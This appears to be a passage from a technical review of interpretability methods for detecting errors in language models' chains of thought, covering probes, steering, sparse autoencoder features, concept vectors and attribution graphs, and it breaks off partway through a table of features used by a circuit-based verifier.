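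Compared with ordinary chains of thought, using the probe raised Llama 2's average accuracy across five text-only tasks by 3.7 percentage points with 7 billion parameters, 1.5 with 13 billion and 3.3 with 70 billion. Part of this gain comes from considering several candidates. A majority vote over three sampled chains reached 52.7% with the smallest model, against 53.3% for the probe. But choosing at random among the same candidates did worse than the probe, and often worse than an ordinary chain, so the confidence score carries some information.

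The gains nearly disappear in models trained to reason. With a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe averaged 83.7%, compared with 83.5% for an ordinary chain. For the 7-billion version, two tables in the paper give different GSM8K results, so the average advantage over majority voting is either 0.9 points or 0.1. Even with Llama 2 7B, accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 24.4% to 25.2%. The probe picked out GPT-4o's errors 85% of the time, but it didn't help the model avoid many of its own. No probe can choose a correct candidate when all three are wrong.

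### Is the probe detecting a hard problem?

A probe can also predict success before the model writes any reasoning steps. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) recorded activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B at the last token of the prompt. They trained probes on these activations to predict whether the chain of thought would end in the right answer, using 10,000 mathematics problems per dataset, half of which the model solved. For comparison, they trained BERT to make the same prediction from the text alone. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 test problems, where chance is 50%.

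| Model and problems | Text only, before the chain | Probe, before the chain | Probe, after the full chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, algebra (AQuA) | 53.5% | 60.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama, olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 75.9% |
| Llama, Chinese school exams | 66.2% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| Mistral, algebra (AQuA) | 60.1% | 64.7% | 80.2% |
| Mistral, olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% | 75.9% |
| Mistral, Chinese school exams | 65.5% | 67.1% | 71.4% |

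Before the chain begins, the probe can only use information about the problem and how well the model handles problems of that kind. For Llama on olympiad problems, the probe was as accurate at that point as after the full chain. The algebra results are more encouraging for detecting bad reasoning, since accuracy rose by 9 points for Llama and 15 for Mistral as the chain progressed.

BERT's results show how much of the early signal is visible in the question's wording. The probe outperformed BERT by 1.6 to 7.3 points. Afzal and colleagues appear to have picked the best layer using the same problems they tested the probe on, which could account for a point or two of its advantage.

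A score can reach a high AUROC by tracking only how difficult each problem is. Suppose a model attempts two problems ten times each, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. A score that gives every attempt at the easy problem the same high value and every attempt at the hard one the same low value has an AUROC of 90%. If we compare only attempts at the same problem, its AUROC is 50%, because it can't distinguish correct attempts from incorrect ones.

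Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how this works in general. An overall AUROC is a weighted average,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}},$$

where $\lambda$ is now the share of right–wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. If a study predicts only the outcome of one chain per problem, $\lambda$ is zero, and its AUROC can't separate a good judge of reasoning from a good judge of difficulty.

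Bulut predicted whether each of 192,000 DeepSeek-R1 chains would succeed, using how often the model solved the same problem in its other attempts. This score had an AUROC of 87.3% without using anything from the chain itself. Bulut also rebuilt a published probe that predicts success from the first few tokens. After four tokens, the probe had an AUROC of 84.9% across problems but 49.6%, about chance, within a problem. A probe designed to find differences within problems found only a small signal, mostly in three problems that the model rarely failed.

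*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) shows why the choice of baseline matters. Eight tokens into the chain, a baseline combining text length and next-token uncertainty had an AUROC of 59%, and the paper's probe scored more than 21 points higher. This result rules out some simple explanations, but neither baseline signal directly measures how hard the problem is.

Bulut's experiment used two small models and a test set of 17 problems. Predictions based on facts about the question had an AUROC of 83%, and adding internal signals from the first 512 tokens raised it to 85%. The 95% interval for the change was −5 to +17 points, which includes zero but doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. Bulut doesn't extend the negative result to probes at intermediate answers, where the model has written something specific that could be right or wrong.

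Some evidence points to a signal beyond difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports tests of a looped transformer 48 tokens into its replies. Among replies that had not yet stated an answer, a probe on activations had an AUROC of 75.8%, compared with 64.1% for a classifier that counts words in the question and the reply so far, but only 45 of those 412 replies were wrong. On 599 new questions, the activations did barely better than the model's token probabilities and features of the problem (63.2% against 62.0%). Some signal also remained in comparisons between two answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

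Zhang and colleagues could make a similar comparison, because one chain in their data can contain both wrong and right answers, but they don't report one. Their token saving doesn't show that the probe detects more than difficulty either. A probe that detected only difficulty would stop the model at its first answer on easy problems and let it continue on hard ones, which could also beat stopping after a fixed number of answers.

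### Hedging, position and new tasks

Some of the signal may come from what the model writes about its own progress. Afzal and colleagues noticed that when Mistral got algebra problems wrong, it often wrote complaints about the question. In one chain, it calculates 25/189, doesn't find it among the options, and writes that there "seems to be a mistake in the options provided". BERT's accuracy on these problems rose from 60.1% before the chain to 71.8% after it, probably because of such remarks. A probe could also use these remarks, but a reader could find them in the text without one.

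Position in the chain is another possible shortcut. Reasoning models tend to stop some time after they find an answer that passes their checks, so later answers are probably right more often than earlier ones. A probe that detected only how far the chain had progressed might therefore do better than chance.

| Study | Control for difficulty | Control for wording or position | Test on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
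| Zhang and colleagues | None | None for the probe itself | Yes, with mixed results |
| Chen and colleagues | Right and wrong steps from the same problems | Same positions; one paraphrase example | Only through the search for better steps |
| Afzal and colleagues | Partial: BERT reads the question | BERT also reads the chain | None |

A probe that detects correctness in general should work on kinds of problems it wasn't trained on. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the 8B Llama model. Each row below is a probe, and each column gives its AUROC on one dataset.

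| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82% | 80% | 69% | 56% |
| MATH | 83% | 84% | 76% | 63% |
| Logic puzzles | 77% | 74% | 81% | 67% |

Probes transfer well between the two easier mathematics sets. The probe trained on GSM8K is close to chance on logic puzzles, though the logic probe does surprisingly well on mathematics. Calibration transfers less well. On AIME, the three transferred probes had calibration errors of 0.25 to 0.31, probably because the share of correct answers is so different there. More than three-quarters of the model's answers to the MATH training problems were correct, but the published precision and recall imply that only about one in eight of its AIME answers was. A probability threshold that works on one set of problems could let through many wrong answers on another.

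### Does the model use what a probe finds?

If a model writes 3 × 12 = 38 in the pen problem, a probe might detect the error at the "38" while the model carries on and subtracts 5 from 38. The information is readable, because an outside classifier can extract it. The model uses it only if its own later computation depends on it. (Neither fact tells us whether the step is faithful, since a model could detect that a step is correct and still get its answer another way.)

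Researchers usually test whether a model uses a direction $u$ associated with correctness by steering. They add a multiple of $u$ to the activation, $h' = h + \beta u$, and let the model continue. If the model relies on $u$ to decide whether to trust a step or look for another, its behaviour should change accordingly.

Several attempts to steer a model's reasoning along a probe's direction have found no consistent benefit. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), a probe could estimate a problem's difficulty from every layer of the model. Steering a Qwen model's activations along the probe's direction changed the estimate in later layers but not the length of the model's reasoning. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes work by Yuan and colleagues in which a probe could detect correctness in every model they tried, but steering two of the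 models along the probe's direction did not consistently raise accuracy.

Nwadike and colleagues ran the most thorough search. They trained a transformer with only 3 million parameters on ChainSearch, a version of the numbers game from the television show *Countdown*. The model gets six numbers and a target, combines two numbers at a time, and writes BACK when it abandons an attempt. For example, given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, it can calculate 10 × 50 = 500 and then 500 − 75 = 425. The model solves about 71% of problems. Every point in the chain can be labeled by whether the target is still reachable from the current numbers and by whether the final answer will be correct.

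Nwadike and colleagues found that probes predicted the final answer's correctness better than chance early in the chain, and with an AUROC of about 94% by the end. The rise was similar when they excluded chains with more than eight uses of BACK, so unusually long searches don't explain it.

They built steering directions in three ways: from the probe's weights, from the difference between average activations in correct and incorrect chains, and by directly optimising a vector to make correct final answers more likely. They added these to attention heads and other parts of the model at various positions and strengths. In the best results on 256 test problems, an optimised vector corrected five wrong answers and spoiled three right ones, and a difference of averages corrected five and spoiled four. Steering all 22 available heads with the probe's direction corrected three and spoiled seven.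 On 512 problems, steering the heads that best separated correct from incorrect chains had no consistent advantage over steering random heads.

A result of five against three rules out a large improvement, but not one of 2 or 3 percentage points. Nwadike and colleagues also compared steering strengths on as few as 16 validation problems, so they may have missed better settings. Their example of a dead end is also mistaken. They state that 6 × 75 = 450 makes 425 unreachable without going back, but 450 − (3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10) = 425. If the automatic labels contain similar mistakes, the reachability directions are less trustworthy. The final-answer labels require only evaluating an expression, but steering with the directions based on them didn't help either.

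### Why does steering work in COMPASS?

In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) report large gains from steering a few attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 12B. They told each model to answer mathematics problems directly, without asking for steps, and recorded every head's output at the end of the prompt. For each head, the direction $\theta$ runs from the average output on problems the model got wrong to the average on those it got right.

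They chose heads by their likely effect on the model's first word, not by how well a probe could read correctness from them. If $\Delta p$ is the difference between the first-token frequencies of right and wrong replies, a head's score is

$$s = \Delta p^{\top}\, W_U W_O\, \sigma\theta ,$$

where $W_O$ carries the head's output into the residual stream, $W_U$ converts the residual stream into logits, and $\sigma$ is the typical spread of the head's output along $\theta$. A high score means that pushing the head along $\theta$ favours the words that usually begin a right reply. They steered the eight highest-scoring heads.

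| GSM8K accuracy | Direct answer | Steered | Asked for a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.8% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.2% | 89.8% | 92.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 49.4% | 88.0% | 96.1% |

In control experiments, both the choice of heads and the steering direction appeared to matter. On 500 competition problems, steering raised Llama's accuracy from 40.8% to 45.0%. Steering eight random heads from the same part of the network gave 41.1%, and using a random direction gave 39.7%. In a GSM8K test, reversing the direction cut accuracy from 65.0% without steering to 46.8%. Steering the heads where probes detected correctness best cut accuracy on the competition problems to 23.6%. Probe performance on a head was therefore a poor guide to whether steering it would help, which agrees with ChainSearch.

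The steering probably changes whether the model shows its work. Right replies most often began with "To" and wrong ones with a dollar sign. Asked how much milk 30 sheep give if half give 1 kg each and half give 2 kg each, Llama answers 15 kg without steering. With steering, it begins "To find the total milk collected", adds 15 and 30, and gets 45. Steering made replies to GSM8K problems about 50% to 110% longer and brought the accuracy of Llama and Qwen close to what they achieve when asked for a chain of thought. The chosen heads are also in the last layer of Llama and the last two layers of Qwen, where they can influence the next word but little or no later computation.

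The two results are then compatible. A ChainSearch model always writes out its search, so steering can't improve its answers by getting it to show its work. Steering would have to make it choose better moves, and the best move differs from problem to problem. One fixed vector can encourage a general behaviour, such as starting a derivation, but it can't specify that a particular problem needs 10 × 50. Nwadike and colleagues cite earlier work that fits this explanation, in which steering models away from excessive reflection raised their accuracy.

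This explanation isn't certain, because the models also differ greatly in size and training, and the studies chose heads by different criteria. Two experiments that Dutta and colleagues don't report would test it. The first is to begin the model's reply with "To" without changing its activations. If the explanation is right, this should give much of the same gain. The second is to apply COMPASS to a model that is already writing a chain of thought, where the gain should mostly disappear.

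A failed steering experiment also doesn't prove that a model makes no use of its information about correctness. Something in the ChainSearch model must determine when it writes BACK, and steering did change how often that happened. The model may combine signals about the current numbers in a way that adding one vector can't reproduce.

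## Do "reasoning features" track reasoning or only its vocabulary?

A vector that separates right chains of thought from wrong ones can mix many differences, including how hard the problem was and how confident the text sounds. Sparse autoencoders split activations into smaller pieces called features, and some researchers have looked for ones that represent reasoning or part of it, such as backtracking. Such a feature would help in judging steps, because if it stayed inactive while the model wrote something that looked like a deduction, the text might not reflect actual reasoning.

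### How researchers find a "reasoning feature"

A sparse autoencoder's encoder turns an activation $x$ into the feature list $f$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x}$. To train them, researchers run a large amount of text through the language model, whose own weights stay fixed, and adjust the encoder and decoder to reduce the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i| .$$

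The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\lambda$ were zero, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once, and few would be likely to mean anything on their own. If $\lambda$ is too high, the autoencoder drops features it needs to rebuild the activation. Some versions replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the $K$ most strongly active features. Nothing in the training refers to reasoning or any other concept, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature stands for.

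The usual way to find reasoning features is to compare how active each feature is on reasoning text and on ordinary text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, followed this recipe to test what it finds. Their reasoning text came from 1,000 hard mathematics problems with worked chains of thought and from a broader set of questions with written reasoning. Their ordinary text came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. They cut the texts into pieces of 64 tokens, recorded each feature's highest value in each piece, and ranked the features by Cohen's $d$:

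$$d = \frac{\text{mean on reasoning text} - \text{mean on ordinary text}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}} .$$

For example, a feature that averages 3 on reasoning text and 1 on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 2.5, has a $d$ of 0.8, a large effect by convention. Ma and colleagues kept the top 100 features for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, across six open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. In the three main models, the average $d$ of these features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04.

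The features separate the two kinds of text. But chains of thought also contain more words like "wait" and "therefore" than web pages do, and much more mathematics, so a feature that detects only the word "wait" could rank near the top.

### Adding the words without the reasoning

For each feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most in the reasoning text, then inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They put three tokens at the start, scattered them through the text, or used them to replace random words. They also tried phrases of two or three tokens, and tokens with the words that usually come before them. They calculated Cohen's $d$ between the altered and unaltered texts, and classified each feature by its strongest response to any kind of insertion. The table covers the three main models.

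| Response to the inserted words | Cohen's $d$ | Average share of features | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% | 23–66% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% | 6–16% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% | 14–25% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2, or not significant | 26% | 10–55% |

The paper's main figure, that 45–90% of the features responded to the words alone, includes small responses. At a $d$ of 0.2, an altered text would activate the feature more than an unaltered one only about 56% of the time. Counting the strongest of several responses also makes it more likely that a feature is included by chance. The large responses are better evidence. For 44% of the features, a few words in ordinary text had about as much effect as the difference between reasoning and web text that was used to select the features.

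Ma and colleagues also tested 248 of the features with negligible responses using Gemini 3 Pro. For each feature, Gemini examined the texts that activated it and proposed a pattern the feature might detect. It then wrote text that fits the pattern but contains no reasoning, and paraphrased the original reasoning. Text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it raised the feature's activation to at least half of its maximum on the reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind.

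Every feature had counterexamples of both kinds. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classified 236 of them with high confidence as detecting something else. Many activated on openers such as "Let's break down", and others on formal phrases such as "We are given".

This test is very demanding. With ten rounds of attempts, Gemini could probably also find counterexamples to many features whose meaning nobody disputes, such as a feature for the colour green, so it would help to know how often those features pass the test. A feature could also be active for both a word and the reasoning that usually comes with it, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule this out.

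### Why sparsity favours simple patterns

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect features for cue words. They model a reasoning activation as $h = a v_1 + b g$. The direction $v_1$ stands for a cue that recurs in most reasoning text, such as "wait". The random vector $g$ stands for whatever varies between pieces of reasoning, and is spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. Even if the autoencoder has a feature for each of these directions, the sparsity penalty subtracts $\lambda/2$ from every value and sets values below $\lambda/2$ to zero.

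Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1, $\lambda$ is 0.4, and $g$ is spread over 100 directions. The cue has a value of 1 and keeps 0.8 of it. The varied part has a typical value of only 0.1 in each direction, which is below the cut-off of 0.2, so most of it disappears. In general, the expected share of its squared length that survives is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b} .$$

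In this example $u$ is 2 and the limit is 5.4%. With 400 directions, it is below 0.01%.

The result assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If backtracking always added the same vector to the activation, the autoencoder would keep that vector as easily as the one for "wait". Ma and colleagues present the model to motivate their experiments, not as a description of how real autoencoders train.

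They also say that their conclusions concern single features. A model could spread information about reasoning over many features, or store it in a form that no single feature captures. A probe that reads a whole activation could still use that information.

### Luck among thousands of features

Chance, as well as shared vocabulary, can make a feature appear to track reasoning when it doesn't. If researchers test 16,384 features at the usual 5% significance level, about 819 should pass even if none has anything to do with reasoning.

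Chance can't explain the features that Ma and colleagues selected. With 1,000 texts of each kind, the largest $d$ among 16,384 unrelated features would be roughly 0.18, far below 0.68. Chance is more likely to produce misleading features when there are few examples, as there often are in comparisons of right and wrong chains.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls these false discoveries with knockoffs, a statistical method that creates a fake copy of each feature. The copies correlate with one another as the real features do, but add no information about the label the researcher wants to predict. A single classifier learns to predict the label from both the real features and the copies. If it gives feature $j$ the weight $\beta_j$ and its copy the weight $\tilde\beta_j$, the feature's score is $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$.

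A feature with no connection to the label is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of very negative scores therefore indicates how many very positive scores are due to luck. The method selects every feature with a score of at least $\tau$, the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of features with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number of features with } W_j \ge t} \le q .$$

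With $q = 0.1$, at most 10% of the selected features should be false discoveries on average.

Enkhbayar tried this on film reviews, with the 512 most active of 32,768 features in Pythia-70M, a very small open model. The method selected 129 features as related to whether a review was positive or negative. For that many to pass, no more than 11 features could have had equally strong negative scores. The other 75% may still carry relevant signal, contrary to Enkhbayar's conclusion, because a feature can fail when the evidence is weak or when a similar feature already gives the classifier the same information. The 10% guarantee is also only approximate here, since the method generates the fake copies as if feature values followed a bell curve, while sparse features are zero most of the time.

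Knockoffs wouldn't remove the features that Ma and colleagues object to, because a feature for "wait" really is associated with reasoning text. Knockoffs only guard against associations that arise by chance, so researchers also need something like the insertion test to catch features that respond only to vocabulary.

### Features that change the answer

Other studies intervene on the features. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (2026), Chen, Plaat and van Stein ran a model twice on the same grade-school mathematics problem, once with three worked examples with step-by-step solutions in the prompt and once with only the problem. They replaced some feature values in the problem-only run with those from the worked-example run, decoded the result back into an activation, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

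In Pythia-2.8B, copying the 20 features that differed most between the runs usually made the correct answer more probable. In Pythia-70M, the effects were erratic and often harmful. Chen, Plaat and van Stein conclude that a chain of thought makes reasoning more faithful, but only in large enough models.

Reasoning is faithful only if the model uses the steps it writes. The experiment can't establish this, because it took the features from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any steps. It shows at most that worked examples change the model's internal state in a way that helps with the answer. Even if the answer becomes more probable, it may still be far from the model's first choice.

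Random features often worked better than the top-ranked ones, and in one example the gain rose from 1.2 to 4.3. Chen, Plaat and van Stein suggest that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features, which would fit the possibility that Ma and colleagues leave open. But most random features should be inactive in both runs, and copying an inactive feature changes nothing. Chen and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for the two kinds of prompt and don't explain in the main text how they matched the features. If they matched them by position in the list, the copied values could have had unrelated meanings, which may explain why random features did better.

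He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*. They compared prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning with prompts that ask for a direct answer, and listed the features whose activity differed most at the first generated token. They then steered with each feature and kept those that improved the answers. This second stage matters because it selects features by their effect, whereas the recipe that Ma and colleagues tested selects them only by their activity.

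With a direct-answer prompt, Llama 3.1 8B solved 24.5% of grade-school problems. When He and colleagues boosted one feature at the first token only, it solved 73.3%, close to the 79.3% it reached when prompted to reason step by step. Its average reply grew from 17 tokens to 83. As with COMPASS, much of the gain probably comes from getting the model to write out its steps.

He et al. argue that the feature responds to more than vocabulary. When they asked the model to restate each problem using "First", "Next" and "Therefore" without doing any calculations, the feature was even less active than with a direct-answer prompt. This is useful evidence, but if they measured the feature at the first generated token, as they did when selecting it, the model hadn't yet written any of the cue words. The feature might then have been detecting the instruction not to calculate.

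He and colleagues also suppressed 25 such features in Qwen3-4B while it wrote out its steps. Accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the replies became slightly longer (479 tokens instead of 421), so the features do more than make the model write at length. To show that the features are specific to reasoning, the researchers would also need to suppress 25 other features equally strongly, since any large disturbance could cause arithmetic errors.

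Even if the feature triggers reasoning, it can't be used to judge individual steps, because it peaks in the first few tokens and then fades, and more activity doesn't mean better answers. He et al. describe it as a signal that the model has entered a reasoning mode, not as a predictor of correctness.

### Why an active feature may do nothing

Ma and colleagues also tried steering with the three top-ranked features in one layer of Gemma 3 12B. None of them raised accuracy. One left the AIME 2024 score unchanged at 26.7%, while another cut accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%. That drop doesn't show that the model needs the feature to reason, because a strong enough push in almost any direction can disrupt a model. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the model may often have failed to give a usable answer.

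Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows that a feature can accompany an answer without causing it. When a model answers a question about the colour of grass, two transcoder features for "green" are active on the same token. Similar texts activate them, and both directly make green-related words more likely. Inhibiting one changes the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other leaves it unchanged. They differ in the later features they connect to, which are for naming colours in the first case and for writing colour codes in the second. When the question asks for green's code instead, inhibiting the second feature changes the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

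Anthropic's researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to be that one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each feature. Adding the words that each feature favours and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, but the result suggests that the texts that activate a feature, which researchers usually rely on to name it, are weak evidence of whether it will affect a given answer.

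### Do correct chains grow more confident?

Another approach is to choose the concept first and then find its direction. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write pairs of stories with the same characters and setting, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite. For each of 1,036 concepts, they subtracted the average activation on 1,000 opposite stories from the average on 1,000 concept stories to get a concept vector. The vector's cosine similarity with a new activation shows how strongly the concept is present there.

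They applied the vectors to Qwen3-8B's chains of thought on 198 questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 problems from MATH-500. They divided each chain into 50 equal parts and tracked two vectors that contrast expressing uncertainty with sounding sure. Correct and incorrect chains began at similar levels. Correct chains then stayed less uncertain and turned sharply towards confidence near the end, while incorrect chains remained uncertain.

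Of the 698 chains, 127 were incorrect, and 63 of those never finished. An unfinished chain has no conclusion in which the model could sound confident, so these chains alone could produce much of the late difference. The study also has only one chain per question, so the vectors may be tracking problem difficulty. The published curves are group averages and don't show how well the vectors would identify a single wrong chain.

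When whole chains were compared, correct chains aligned more with keeping track of intermediate results, while incorrect chains aligned more with planning and admitting ignorance. Scherbakov and colleagues ranked only a fixed set of 16 concepts in this analysis, which limits the risk of chance findings if they chose the set in advance.

Readers may not need activations to see this pattern. Both vectors are about how the text is phrased, and a reader can notice "I'm not sure" turning into "so the answer is". In the training stories, a simple word count separated a concept from its opposite with a median AUROC of 98.6%. But the vectors don't depend on just a few words. When Scherbakov and colleagues replaced the 60 most distinctive words with neutral ones for ten concepts, eight of the new vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 with the originals. None of the ten was an uncertainty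 concept, though, and many less distinctive words remained.

Words carry some information about correctness. *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) found that words such as "guess" and "stuck" were more common in wrong chains from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For DeepSeek-R1 on competition mathematics, the share of sentences with a hedging word correlated at −0.24 with correctness, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 65% if the shares are roughly bell-shaped. The correlation was only −0.10 on much harder questions, and it was weaker for Claude on both sets. *CoRA* (2026) reports that surface features of the text often predict correctness with an AUROC of only 50–60% on medical and science questions, though they do better on mathematics.

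A weak signal of this kind could still produce clearly separated average curves over hundreds of chains, so the curves don't show that the concept vectors do any better than the words. Length is another simple baseline. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that trace length predicts correctness about as well as models' stated confidence. Unfinished chains are an extreme case of long traces.

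*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* reports a similar pattern in five models, with uncertainty falling more steeply in correct chains. Its uncertainty profiles predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 80.7%, well above the figures for hedging words, although the models and problems differ. The first few hundred tokens were enough to reach 80.1%, so most of this signal doesn't come from a late rise in confidence.

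Scherbakov and colleagues could settle much of this with the chains they already have. They would need to leave out unfinished chains, predict correctness from hedging words and length, and then check whether adding the concept vectors improves the prediction.

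## Can the path of computation reveal a faulty step?

A feature can be active without affecting the answer, as the two features for "green" showed. An attribution graph is meant to separate the features that contribute to a prediction from those that are merely active at the same time. If models compute wrong steps differently from right ones, the graphs for those steps may differ too, and a classifier could learn the difference without anyone interpreting each feature.

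### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version of the method, which begins by replacing the model's MLPs with transcoders trained to imitate them. Only about a hundred features are active at each token. In Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders, a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one, whereas a per-layer transcoder writes only to its own layer.

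In an 18-layer research model, the version with transcoders chose the same next token as the original only about half the time, on a test that left out the easiest predictions. To study a particular text, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add fixed error terms to make up for what the transcoders missed. They also hold the attention weights and the layers' rescaling factors at their original values. The altered model then gives exactly the original output for that text, and the input to each feature becomes a sum of contributions.

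Each contribution is an edge in the graph. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is its linear influence, meaning how much the target's input rises when $a_s$ rises by 1. The influence covers every route through the residual stream and the attention heads that doesn't pass through another feature. In the pen problem, a feature that promotes the answer 31 might receive these contributions:

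| Source | Activation | Linear influence | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature for "36" | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Feature for subtraction | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Feature for addition | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Error term | – | – | 0.2 |

The contributions add up to 2.2, and the feature becomes active if that exceeds its threshold.

A source can also affect the output indirectly. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and rescale them so that each node's inputs sum to 1. The "36" feature then supplies 1.5/2.8, or 54%, of the input to the feature for 31. If that feature supplies 60% of the input to the output, "36" has an influence of 0.54 × 0.6 = 0.32 by this route. With the rescaled edges in a matrix $M$, the total influence over routes of every length is

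$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = (I-M)^{-1} - I .$$

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the most influential edges between them. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, which can still be hundreds, and one five-hundredth of the edges.

A graph is a hypothesis about the model, so Ameisen and colleagues test it by changing features in the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph shows one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as expected if the paths are separate. Across many features, the graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect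 of switching the first one off. The estimates were much less accurate for effects many layers later, because small differences between the real model and its replacement accumulate.

### Why did the head attend there?

Because the method holds attention weights fixed, the graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that token, which is sometimes the most interesting part. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a direct edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show how the model picked out that word. Similarly, if a model calculates the number of broken pens from the 12 when it should use the 5, the graph can show that the 12 contributed but not why the model attended to it.

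Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention. If a sparse autoencoder splits the residual stream at each position into features, a head's attention score splits into pairs of features:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} f_a\, g_b \left(u_a^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, u_b\right) + \text{terms for biases and errors}.$$

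Here $f_a$ and $g_b$ are feature activations at the attending token $i$ and the attended token $j$, and $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the features' directions. A large positive term means that this pair of features makes the head attend more to $j$. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge to find which heads to examine. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from these heads' keys made the model predict common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

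In one example, Kamath and colleagues studied how Haiku checks a calculation. Asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, Haiku answers "Yes", and if the 5 becomes a 6, it answers "No". They found no clear evidence that it first calculates the sum and then compares it with 23. Some heads attend from the 23 to the 5 when the numbers fit together, and others attend to the 6 when they don't. A feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5 helps direct both kinds of head. *The Validation Gap* (2025) also found separate circuits for computing and checking arithmetic in smaller models. Copying a late-layer activation at the result into an earlier part of the computation made Qwen-2.5-1.5B much better at detecting certain errors. A model may therefore have the right result available and still accept a wrong one in its chain of thought.

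The extended method explains attention scores before the softmax, so a person still has to work out why other tokens received less attention. Error terms can also hide where an important feature came from. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, presented at ICML in 2026, still describes a lack of tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token.

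### Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used the original kind of graph, with fixed attention, to predict whether a step is correct. The team, at Meta, calls its method Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). It has four stages, which they applied to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

1. They trained a per-layer transcoder for every MLP on 10 billion tokens of general text. Each transcoder has 131,072 features and keeps the 128 most active ones at each token.
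2. For every reasoning step, they built an attribution graph at the step's last token, tracing back from up to 10 likely next tokens.
3. They pruned the graph to about 80% of the influence and summarised it in several dozen numbers.
4. They trained a gradient boosting classifier on these numbers. This is a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the previous ones.

The numbers fall into three families:

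| Family | Examples |
|---|---|
| Global statistics | Number of active features; probability of the likeliest next token; uncertainty over next tokens |
| Node statistics | Average and highest activation; influence of the error terms; active features in each layer |
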